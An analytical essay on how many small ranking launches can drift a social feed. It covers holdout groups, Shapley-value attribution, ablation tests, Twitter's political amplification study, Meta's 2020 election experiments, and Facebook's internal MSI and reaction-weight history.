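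The year of 166 launches would do rather badly by this standard. Its recorded gains add up to 21.6%, and removing the luck introduced by selection leaves 10.8%. If a fifth of the remaining gain faded and overlap between concurrent tests took another 0.6 points, the holdout would show about 8.0%, or 37% of the sum. Yet selection alone accounts for 10.8 of the missing 13.6 points.

A gap like this shows that the launches achieved less than the company thought. It doesn't show that the platform has begun to optimize something else, because the sum and the total both measure the metric the company was trying to raise. The gap can even shrink while the change in what the platform optimizes grows. In the earlier version of the model with half the noise, the true gain was 80% of the recorded gain, which would meet Martini's standard, but the fall in posts from friends more than doubled.

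The company can find that fall only by comparing the two groups on posts from friends. A team that uses its holdout for a performance review has little reason to make that comparison.

### What Twitter's holdout revealed about politics

Twitter's longest-running public holdout began in 2016, when the company introduced a feed ranked by machine learning. It kept a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and used a random 4% with the ranked feed as the comparison group. Twitter also assigned new accounts at random when people created them, so the holdout didn't become increasingly made up of long-standing users. By 2020, it included nearly 2 million daily active accounts.

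Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used these groups to study whether ranking favoured some political parties over others. For each party, they calculated the share of users in each group who encountered a post by one of its legislators, meaning that at least half of the post stayed on screen for half a second. They then calculated

amplification = (share reached with ranking ÷ share reached without ranking) − 1

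so 0% means equal reach and 100% means that ranking doubled the party's reach.

The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking amplified all the major parties. Users with the chronological feed saw fewer posts overall, so this is not very surprising, and the differences between parties are more informative. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main party of the right significantly more than the main party of the left. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the United Kingdom, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

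However, Huszár and colleagues found no significant association between party and amplification when they looked at individual politicians. Both findings can be true because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 users to 200. If a party's two politicians once reached the same 100 people and now reach different people, the party's reach grows from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%. If their audiences never overlapped, it grows from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%.

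Twitter's models predicted likes, retweets and replies, and the paper doesn't mention the company testing any launch for its effect on political parties. The researchers could still measure this effect four years later by combining Twitter's records of which posts people saw with a list of legislators. A company that keeps a holdout and detailed enough records therefore doesn't have to foresee every quality that might drift.

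The groups were not perfectly separate. Users with the chronological feed saw posts that ranked users had shared, and they still received recommendations in search and notifications. Some users in the ranked group switched to newest-first, but the researchers counted them as ranked. Huszár and colleagues expect users' influence on one another to shrink the measured differences, so the real effects of ranking may be larger.

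The study's more serious limit as evidence of aggregate drift is that it compares ranking with no ranking. The political difference may have appeared as soon as Twitter launched the ranked feed, as a side effect of that one large decision, or it may have grown through the many later changes. A single estimate from 2020 can't show which. Twitter would need to calculate the same figures for each year since 2016, or keep another group on the 2016 version of its ranking. Even a yearly series would need careful interpretation, because politicians and their followers also changed over those years.

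### What a holdout misses

A holdout cannot reveal a change in something the company doesn't measure. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also compared Twitter's ranking with chronological order, but used readers' own judgments of the posts. Ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Records of views and likes don't contain such judgments, so a company would have to survey people in both groups to find these differences.

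Authors who adapt to the ranking system cause a different problem, because their posts reach both groups. Suppose 10% of posts on a platform are arguments, and the January ranker shows them in that proportion. The year's launches double their share of the new feed to 20%. Authors notice that arguments do well and write more of them, until they make up 20% of all posts. The holdout's feed is now 20% arguments and everyone else's is 40%. Comparing the two groups shows an increase of 20 percentage points, but the share in everyone else's feed has actually risen by 30 points since January.

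Martini warns of a related failure in markets, where a change can look good because the treatment group takes scarce goods from the control group. Each test shows a gain, but the launches together may achieve nothing. He thinks a holdout may give some warning, but it has the same flaw because it is also an A/B test.

Machine-learning models are also hard to keep constant in a holdout. If the company freezes the holdout's model in January, the model gets worse as its data ages, which makes the launches look better than they were. If the company retrains it on everyone's data, the rankers again learn from each other's users.

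People who leave can distort the result if analysts average only over active users. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people who visit ten times a month, and the launches drive 100 people away but raise visits among the rest to 10.5. Visits per active user rise 5%, but visits per person originally assigned fall 5.5%. Analysts can avoid this distortion by counting everyone in the original groups, with zero visits for those who left. This works only if the company can recognize people over time, and Martini considers holdouts unreliable for logged-out visitors, whose cookies expire.

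Companies limit the size and length of a holdout because engineers must keep the old version working, support staff must know which users lack a feature, and the company gives up gains from the users it holds out. Statsig warns that if the old version breaks for 1% of users and nobody notices, months of data become worthless. Instagram once made its advertising holdout too large, and shrinking it took months of work that put the experiment at risk. Companies usually exempt bug fixes, legal requirements and infrastructure changes from holdouts, so the measured total may leave out some launches that affect ranking.

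CRO Learning Hub reports a more basic objection, which it attributes to the practitioner Schaun Wheeler among others. Without experiments, a company would still have changed its product, by intuition or by copying competitors. This is a good reason not to treat the holdout result as the value of experimentation. The old system is still the right comparison for aggregate drift, because the question is what the launches changed. That comparison is useful only while people on the old version behave normally, and they may eventually give up or find workarounds.

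Sigerson and colleagues list evolving treatments, in which a company keeps adding changes to one side of a long experiment, among the open challenges in their field. They ask how to infer the long-term effect of the final version, and whether short experiments could help isolate the effects of individual refinements and the interactions between them. The paper leaves combined effects out of its scope, even where a holdout exists, so it doesn't propose a standard method. When a holdout shows a disappointing total, Martini advises checking the testing process, starting with whether the tests had enough users, instead of looking for a launch to blame. That may well explain overstated gains, but it won't show which launches pushed friends' posts down the feed.

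## Methods for assigning a result to one decision

Suppose a holdout shows in December that the year's launches have cut posts from friends by 2.2%, and the company wants to know which launches were responsible. Analysts call this attribution, which means dividing an observed outcome among the decisions that may have caused it. If each launch's effect didn't depend on which others were live, precise enough tests would show how much each one contributed. But when launches interact, several different divisions can all be correct, because they answer different questions.

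### Three launches and one loss

Suppose three launches each put something new near the top of a feed: larger video previews (A), suggested accounts (B) and a row of products (C). Sessions do not change with any one or two of them, because the first post from a friend still fits on the opening screen, but they fall by 0.9% when all three push that post off the screen.

If the company launches them in the order A, B, C, the first two do nothing and C brings the whole loss. But C comes last only by accident of the calendar. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as part of the theory of games, averages a launch's contribution over every possible order. Three launches have six orders, and each launch comes last in two of them, so each gets

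(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 0.9% − 0.9%)/6 = −0.3%

A/B tests give a different answer. If each change is on for a random half of users, A affects only the quarter of users who have both B and C, so its measured effect is −0.9% × ¼, or −0.225%. B and C have the same measured effect, and the three add up to −0.675%. This sum misses a quarter of the loss because the loss occurs only when all three changes are on. If changes interacted only in pairs, the effects measured this way would add up to the correct total.

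After the launches, the company could also run an ablation test, which removes a launched change for a random group of users. Removing any one of the three would bring back the full 0.9%.

| Method | Effect assigned to A, B and C | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each change without the others | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | What does this change do on its own? |
| Follow the launch order | 0, 0, −0.9% | −0.9% | What did this launch add to the system at the time? |
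| Test each change on half of users | −0.225% each | −0.675% | What does this change do on average while half of users have each of the others? |
| Remove one change at a time | −0.9% each | −2.7% | What would the company regain by removing this change now? |
| Shapley value | −0.3% each | −0.9% | What is this launch's share of the total if launch order should not count? |

A company that tested C after launching A and B would see the loss and probably reject C. The loss is easier to miss if three teams test the changes at the same time on small groups. If each test includes 3% of users, only 0.09% of the people who have A also have B and C, and the measured effect of A is −0.0008%, which is too small to detect. All three changes could then launch in the same week.

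For any number of launches n, the Shapley value of A is

φ(A) = sum over S of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S and A) − v(S)]

where S is any set of the other launches, |S| is the number of launches in it, and v is the change in the metric when only those launches are live. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the launches in S come before A. With three launches, it is 1/3 when A comes first, 1/6 when only B precedes it, 1/6 when only C does, and 1/3 when both do. The test on half of users gives each of these four situations a weight of 1/4. That difference in weights is why one method assigns A a loss of 0.3% and the other 0.225%.

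*Explaining the "Why* (2026) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies: the shares add up to the total, a launch that adds nothing to any combination gets zero, two launches that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares, and the shares for the sum of two metrics equal the sums of their shares. The equal split in the example therefore follows from a fairness rule, not from a measurement showing that A caused 0.3% of the loss.

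An average can also hide opposing effects. Suppose launch D raises sessions by 0.3% on its own but lowers them by 0.3% once launch E is live. Its Shapley value, the average over the two possible orders, is zero, the same as for a launch that does nothing. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which applies Shapley values to changes in the wording of simulated surveys, addresses this ambiguity by also reporting the effect of a change alone and the effect of leaving it out. For launch A, those figures are zero and 0.9%, which describe its effect better than the average of 0.3% does.

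### Shapley values at Amazon Music

In *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments*, Buchholz, Bellini and colleagues (2022) applied the method to three experiments that ran on Amazon Music for two weeks in July 2021. Each experiment showed new editorial music content to a random group of users, and the groups overlapped. Using millions of observations, they estimated that running all three experiments at once had reduced the overall click-through rate by 1.27%, compared with running none. They wanted to divide that loss among the experiments.

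Not every user had all three experiments, so the researchers calculated Shapley values separately for each combination and weighted them by the share of users who had it. They compared the result with two simpler methods. The first was the ordinary comparison of users with and without an experiment, regardless of which other experiments they had. The second split each user group's loss equally among the experiments active in that group.

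| Method | Experiment 0 | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | −1.33% | −0.87% | −1.28% | −3.48% |
| Equal split | −0.59% | −0.24% | −0.44% | −1.27% |
| Shapley value | −10.19% | +7.93% | +0.99% | −1.27% |

In the first two rows, every figure has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The Shapley values for experiments 0 and 1 differ from zero, with intervals of −12.31% to −7.90% and 4.45% to 10.97%. Experiment 0 substantially reduced clicking among the few users who had only that experiment, but did not reduce it among users who had all three. About 66% of users had all three, so their results dominated the ordinary comparison and masked the reduction.

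Buchholz and colleagues conclude that the platform should switch off experiment 0, but the Shapley value alone doesn't justify that decision. If Amazon planned to show all three kinds of content to everyone, the relevant comparison would be between users with all three experiments and users with only experiments 1 and 2. In the Shapley value for users with all three, that comparison has a weight of only 1/3, the same as the effect of experiment 0 alone. Few users can have had experiment 0 alone. If each experiment independently reached the same share of users, that share was about 87%, and about 1.5% of users had only experiment 0.

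The method also requires a result for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁵⁰ results for the year with 166 launches. Buchholz and colleagues note that the time for an exact calculation grows exponentially, and they leave approximations to future work.

An analyst can approximate a Shapley value by averaging over a random sample of orders. This works well for explaining a computer model because rerunning the model takes little time, but a platform has to show each combination to real people for a week or two. A sample of 1,000 orders of 166 launches would pass through up to 165,000 versions of the system, many of which wouldn't run because later code depends on earlier launches. A company could instead treat each quarter's launches as one unit, which leaves 16 combinations, but it would learn only which quarter to examine.

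Working out which test caused a result can be worthwhile when only a few tests overlap. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* describes three machine-learning models at LinkedIn that received equal credit in standard reports, although one was the main cause of the result.

### Contribution and responsibility

Buchholz and colleagues call their division fair and suggest that a platform could use it to limit the loss each experiment causes users. This may be a sensible way to split a shared loss among teams, but a team's share does not show whether the team could have foreseen the loss.

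In the three-launch example, suppose A and B launch in spring without reducing sessions. In November, C's team tests its row of products on top of them, sees the 0.9% fall in sessions, and launches anyway because sales rise. Each launch still has a Shapley value of −0.3%, but most people would hold C's team and its reviewers responsible for nearly all of the loss, because the teams behind A and B could not have known what C's team would add six months later.

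If all three teams instead launch in the same week after testing on small groups, the shares are again equal, but none of the teams had evidence of harm. Responsibility may then lie with the manager who decided that nobody had to test the three changes together. The manager's decision has no Shapley value because the calculation divides the loss only among launches.

Who is at fault also matters little when choosing a repair. Removing any one of the three changes restores the full 0.9%, so the company should remove the one it values least, even if that is A and C's team is at fault.

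### Removing a change after launch

A company that suspects a particular decision caused a result can test this by removing the change, either for a random group of users (an ablation test) or for everyone (a rollback). A rollback gives weaker evidence because it has no control group. Analysts must compare the days before with the days after, and news, holidays and other launches may also have changed what people did. Google's advertising researchers could not solve this problem with a statistical model.

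Dated records of launches do not always show which change caused a result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) compared the measured quality of AI agents before and after several updates. Two launches by an outside vendor, on 7 and 9 July, fell within the same before-and-after periods as the operator's own update of 16 July, so the comparison could not separate their effects. For an update in April, the record of changes could not rule out that the effect built up slowly, that someone made an unrecorded change, or that the interviewed population shifted.

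An ablation test avoids these problems but can miss a cause when there are two. Suppose either of two launches is enough to push friends' posts off the screen. Removing one changes nothing, because the other still pushes them off, so both look harmless. The Shapley value would assign half of the loss to each launch. A company that faces an unexplained decline, as Facebook did in 2017, could ablate each recent launch in turn and wrongly conclude that none contributed.

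An ablation test's result also differs from the launch-day effect if people have adapted since the launch. In the earlier example of a feed filling with arguments, the ranking change raised their share from 10% to 20%, and authors' response then raised it to 40%. If a single launch had made that ranking change, an ablation test would now find an effect of 20 percentage points, twice the launch-day effect. Even a complete rollback would at first reduce the share only to 20%, and it might stay there until authors changed their habits again.

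Users' habits can make a harmful change look useful. In the earlier advertising example, showing more adverts eventually lowered clicks per search. If the company then runs an ablation test, removing the extra adverts for a random group, that group clicks even less because it has the same learned habits as everyone else. The extra adverts appear to produce a 4.5% gain, although they have caused a 1.8% loss. The company would have to continue the test for months to see whether the group becomes more willing to click again.

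Sharing data between rankers distorts the result here, as it does in ordinary tests. The ranker without the change still learns from the data of users who have the change, and it would no longer receive that data after a full rollback.

### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

A dispute over one of the largest public experiments on ranking shows how these problems affect outside researchers, who usually don't know what a platform launched or when. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports what was in effect an ablation test of Meta's whole ranking system, run with the company around the 2020 US presidential election. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first and compared them with users who had the normal ranked feed.

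On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports the same result as an increase of more than two-thirds when users moved to the chronological feed. The figures agree, since 1/(1 − 0.409) is about 1.69. The study found no significant difference in political polarization between users of the two feeds.

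The chronological feed did not recreate Facebook as it was before ranking. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that Facebook's stock of posts works well only with ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that the experiment could not capture how ranking changes what people write.

The ranked feed also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta altered the control condition by making 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Unlike aggregate drift, these changes were deliberate, but they create the same attribution problem.

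To estimate their effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links that people had shared at least 100 times. They classed more than a thousand news sources as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was around 24% lower than usual. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

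By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for part of the 40.9% reduction. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is scaled to 100, the share in the ranked feed is 59.1. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the share under the usual ranking would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, and the reduction due to ranking would have been 22%. But the period of lower views overlapped with only about 56% of the experiment. Adjusting for that gives a share of about 68 under the usual ranking and a reduction of about 32%.

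On these assumptions, ranking still reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but by less than the published figure. The calculation can't replace a new experiment, because the 24% comes from a before-and-after comparison and Guess and colleagues used a different definition, which counted users with two or more reports against them as untrustworthy sources. If misinformation surged after the election, as Bagchi and colleagues think possible, the 24% may understate the effect of the emergency changes. But the correction should be smaller if the changes also reduced untrustworthy content for users with the chronological feed, who saw posts that their friends had reshared from ranked feeds.

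In a reply quoted in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues said that their results compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used "at the time of the study". They maintained that their conclusions stood and noted that they had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might give different results. The editor of *Science*, which published the study, said that no correction was warranted, according to a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

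The reply is right about the randomized comparison, because both groups were studied during the same autumn. But Bagchi and colleagues are also right that readers could easily think the result describes Facebook's normal ranking. The 2023 abstract calls the ranked feeds "the default algorithms", and later papers describe the result more cautiously. For example, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) notes that a temporary measure may have caused it.

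The two sides also differ on how much the academics knew. Meta says it was open with them about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same project, reports that the academic co-authors asked Meta for more details but did not receive them.

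*Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025) rejects the charge that academics let Meta control how they coded their variables, but agrees that companies have too much power over access to data. In response, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* criticizes the project because none of its original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

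Even with Meta's full list, it would be hard to say which of the 63 changes mattered. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*, describes a leaked congressional memo that covers 12 of them. Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud on 30 November and stopped a set of measures against likely hate speech and incitement in early December. It restored both after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Their effects are hard to separate because Facebook stopped and restored them at nearly the same times, and because the attack would have changed what people posted anyway.

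González-Bailón and colleagues examined about a billion posts that people had reshared at least once and found that misinformation spread far less when intervention was heaviest. Lazer thought the interventions had a large effect, but said in Northeastern University's *Misinformation spread differently than most content on Facebook during the 2020 election* that "we can't really say which one of them mattered". A platform could have found out by randomly assigning users to different sets of interventions, though few companies would want to withhold protections during an emergency.

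Outsiders without internal data have to infer ranking changes from public reactions. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 news organizations fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. That rise makes a general decline in Facebook use an unlikely explanation and supports the paper's claim that Meta had reduced the visibility of news. But reactions also depend on what news organizations post and how readers feel about it. The fall could also follow from either one large ranking change or hundreds of small ones.

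## Internal records from Facebook's News Feed

Outsiders can study Facebook's News Feed between 2017 and 2020 through internal records as well as public reactions. Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's Civic Integrity team, shared internal reports, proposals and staff conversations that reached Congress and the press in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the collection at more than 1,300 documents. Together with the reporting based on them, the documents make it possible to follow the News Feed through an unexplained decline, a new goal and several years of repairs.

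### The decline of 2017

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. Posts people wrote about their own lives, which the company called "original broadcast" posts, had been declining for years, and nothing the company tried seemed to stop the decline. In the Wall Street Journal report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz quote a data scientist who wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams suspected that video and other professional content were part of the cause.

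The decline went unexplained even though Facebook tests so much. This is consistent with many small launches having caused it, but also with people having moved their personal posts to other apps. If video displaced friends' posts, Facebook may not have planned that, but it deliberately encouraged video. Owen (2021) recalls that from about 2016 the company's executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, promoted news video to publishers as their future.

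A cause of this kind would have been hard to find with ordinary tests. Facebook had evidence that people post more when others respond to them. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, describes experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments. Analysts used the results to predict how many extra posts people would write. Suppose a ranking change makes readers leave 2% fewer comments on their friends' posts. In a test on 1% of users, someone with 300 friends has about three in the changed group, so they receive only about 0.02% fewer comments from friends, compared with 2% fewer after the launch. If they then write less, the decline starts after the test has ended, and later tests would miss it just as they would miss ads blindness.

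A Facebook employee described another slow effect in a presentation dated 6 May 2018, "Is Ranking Good?" The employee answered "Probably" and added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote the argument at some length in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. According to the employee, so many experiments and launches had shown the value of ranking that staff took it on faith, and use dropped immediately wherever the company switched ranking off. But the employee argued that ranking also hides posts from people with whom a user has little in common, so accepting a friend request has almost no downside. Friend lists then fill up with acquaintances, friendship on the site comes to mean less, and people share fewer personal things. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*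 quotes the employee's further warning that ranking by engagement "runs the risk of favoring the problematic", since such content is often more engaging. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

If the employee was right about friendships, the experiments that favoured ranking partly measured its side effects. People who lose ranking in a test keep the long friend lists they built up with it, so a chronological feed looks worse to them than it would to people who had never had a ranked one. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a Facebook test in which people without ranking hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow. Facebook normally held those posts back because users complained about them, so turning off ranking also removed earlier fixes for those complaints. Testing the claim about friendships would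 require whole circles of friends to go without ranking together for years.

### A new goal and its points

In response to the decline in engagement, Zuckerberg changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He said publicly that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall, and presented the change as good for users' well-being. Internal memos and training videos also gave the decline in engagement as a reason.

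The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had just over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with the experiments on extra likes and comments. Metz gives these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
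| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, some of which they list at 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words). A five-word insult from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points (30 × 0.3), and a stranger's like 0.3. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the internal note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

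Facebook organized the feed to produce as many "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) as possible, and used the MSI total to judge whether later changes had worked.

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* and said that ranking updates would follow over the next few months. A Facebook spokeswoman later told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change" because Facebook already used likes, comments and shares in ranking. She added that the company had run three tests of the new scale at different strengths before launching it.

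The 2018 change is poor evidence that small launches alone can transform a feed, because the chief executive chose the goal, staff wrote down the weights and the reasons for them, and the company announced the change publicly.

### Results and complaints

In tests from August 2018, time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook daily mostly improved. Metz cites a November 2019 research note that seems to conflict with the fall in time spent, since it lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose during 2018. Both accounts may be right, because time on the whole platform and time in the feed can move in opposite directions.

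The average result hid some losses. By April 2018, analysts had found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India. By the end of September, Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. In repeated company surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. One memo found that users considered content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the extra weight on comments and reshares more than offset this benefit.

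Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list about white people that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If every comment was significant and passed between strangers, the comments alone were worth 144,000 points. Peretti had an obvious interest, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found in November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found a similar pattern. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, because an upsetting story can attract both.

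Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, the researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team said it had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80% because of the ranking change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, with no comparison group, and parties have good reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks. Spain was also in a bitter dispute over Catalan independence. Still, the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, which makes a purely local explanation less likely.

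Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to the Journal: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. His answer is fair, but Facebook's researchers had not claimed that the change was the source of the world's divisions. They had written that it affected what publishers and parties chose to post.

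Researchers outside the company had less information. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of posts by local US parties. Total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although the Democratic parties posted more often. The shift began towards the end of 2018, long after the January announcement. People may have needed time to adapt, or a later, smaller launch may have caused the shift. The researchers said it was difficult to know for sure.

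### Predictions about the next reader

MSI also affected ranking through what Facebook called "downstream MSI", a prediction of how many comments and reshares a post would collect as it passed from one person to the next. Suppose a woman's likely response to her cousin's photo is worth 0.9 points, and her likely response to a political rant is worth 0.6. She has a 2% chance of resharing the rant, and if she does, other people's responses will add about 40 points. This raises the rant's score by 0.02 × 40, or 0.8, to 1.4. The rant goes to the top of her feed, mainly because of how other people might respond to it.

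In a 2019 study described by CMSWire, Facebook's researchers found that people who encountered a post as a share of a share, or "deep reshare," were four times more likely to see misinformation than with a typical photo or link. In India, they were twenty times more likely. In early tests, reducing the role of downstream predictions for posts about civic affairs and health reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

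In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg extending the repair to other kinds of content. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That condition would be hard for almost any effective repair to meet. If people argue under false posts, their arguments raise MSI, so showing fewer of those posts lowers it even if users are happier without them.

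According to the November 2019 note, the ranking team had concluded early that year that optimizing for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". More than a year after that conclusion, a fall in MSI could still block a repair. Facebook may have had other reasons to protect MSI, such as the value of comments to the people who receive them.

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal planning note, describes one such test in more detail. To reduce inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence, the team chose three changes that didn't depend on judging a post's content: slowing posts that were spreading quickly through chains of reshares, lowering the rank of posts reshared more than once, and removing the downstream prediction for all posts. The software that identified civic posts missed many of them in these countries, so the existing fix did not cover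 those posts.

The test was to last a month, with 3% of users divided among three changed versions and 1% in a control group. The team planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". It hoped to learn which change "or combination" worked best. But if each version contained only one change, the test could not measure the effect of combining changes.

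A condition like Zuckerberg's can shape a feed over many decisions. Suppose staff propose 20 fixes, each of which would cut toxic posts by 2%, and half of them measurably lower MSI. If only the other ten launch, toxic posts fall by 18%, compared with 33% if all 20 had launched. Each rejection has a sensible reason, but nobody decides to keep the remaining toxic posts in order to get more comments.

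This fits the idea that the combined effect was unplanned better than the 2018 announcement does, but only partly. Refusing a repair leaves the ranking system as it was, so refusals can explain why a problem lasted but not how it began. Zuckerberg's condition was also a recorded decision. Facebook didn't apply such conditions to every repair in the same way, since it had accepted the civic and health change and made similar changes in countries including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

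Facebook also changed ranking plans when other growth metrics fell. *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*, a New York Times report from 2020, describes a plan to demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world". Facebook reworked the plan after a test showed a fall in sessions.

In written answers to the US Senate, Facebook (2021) said that performance reviews did not depend on any single goal, and that it would not consider an organization successful if its changes raised both engagement and problematic content. Those answers describe how managers rated staff over a review period, so they are compatible with a rule that stops a particular launch because MSI falls.

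### Boosts and demotions that didn't fit together

The clearest case of sensible parts combining badly involved Facebook's demotions, which were meant to lower harmful posts in the feed. Merrill and Oremus (2021) explain in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post report, that an average post had a ranking score of a few hundred, and that Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad. A cut from 300 to 150 is enough to push most posts far down the feed.

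In 2019, a data scientist found that post scores had no upper limit and that a few had reached a billion. Cutting a score that high in half still left the post at the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

A test of the demotion on typical posts would have shown it working well. It failed on posts with extraordinarily high scores, which were also the most likely to reach huge audiences. The scoring formula therefore exempted the most viral harmful posts from demotion, which nobody would have proposed. Merrill and Oremus attribute the problem to boosts for some signals that conflicted with demotions, but they don't trace any of the extreme scores to particular launches.

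Facebook tended to set high weights on new features that it wanted people to adopt. The weight on live video could go as high as 600 times that of a like, which an internal document linked to the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the weight at 60 only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A team that wants people to try a feature has a good reason to ask for a high weight, but if a company grants several such requests, its feed will favour whatever the company is promoting, whether or not users care for it.

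### The weight on an angry reaction

Emoji reactions were another new feature with a high weight. Staff raised doubts early. One asked whether the weighting would produce more controversial posts than agreeable ones, in a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, and another warned that it might let in spam and clickbait. It took Facebook about three years to remove the weight on anger:

| Period | Weight of an angry reaction (like = 1) | Other reactions |
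|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Same weight |
| 2018 | 4 | Same weight |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | Same weight |
| 2020, from about September | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

As the table shows, Facebook gave the fivefold weight to all the new emojis, not just anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly criticizes the Post for a headline that suggests a special reward for anger. This makes the case more relevant here, because Facebook was trying to reward stronger responses in general and gave anger extra weight as a result.

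By 2019, the company's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Staff proposed lowering the weights of some reactions that July and again later in the year, but the weights stayed the same. After one proposal to extend the change worldwide failed at the last minute, an employee wrote that "the voice of caution won out", meaning caution about treating emotions differently. Some of the reasons in the documents would not be captured by any metric. In July 2020, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

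After the weight went to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one document, the change didn't affect how active people were. But at the same time, Facebook raised the weights on "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, each of which had been worth 15 likes. Merrill and Oremus credit the zero weight with the improvement, but they don't report a test that separated its effect from those of the other changes.

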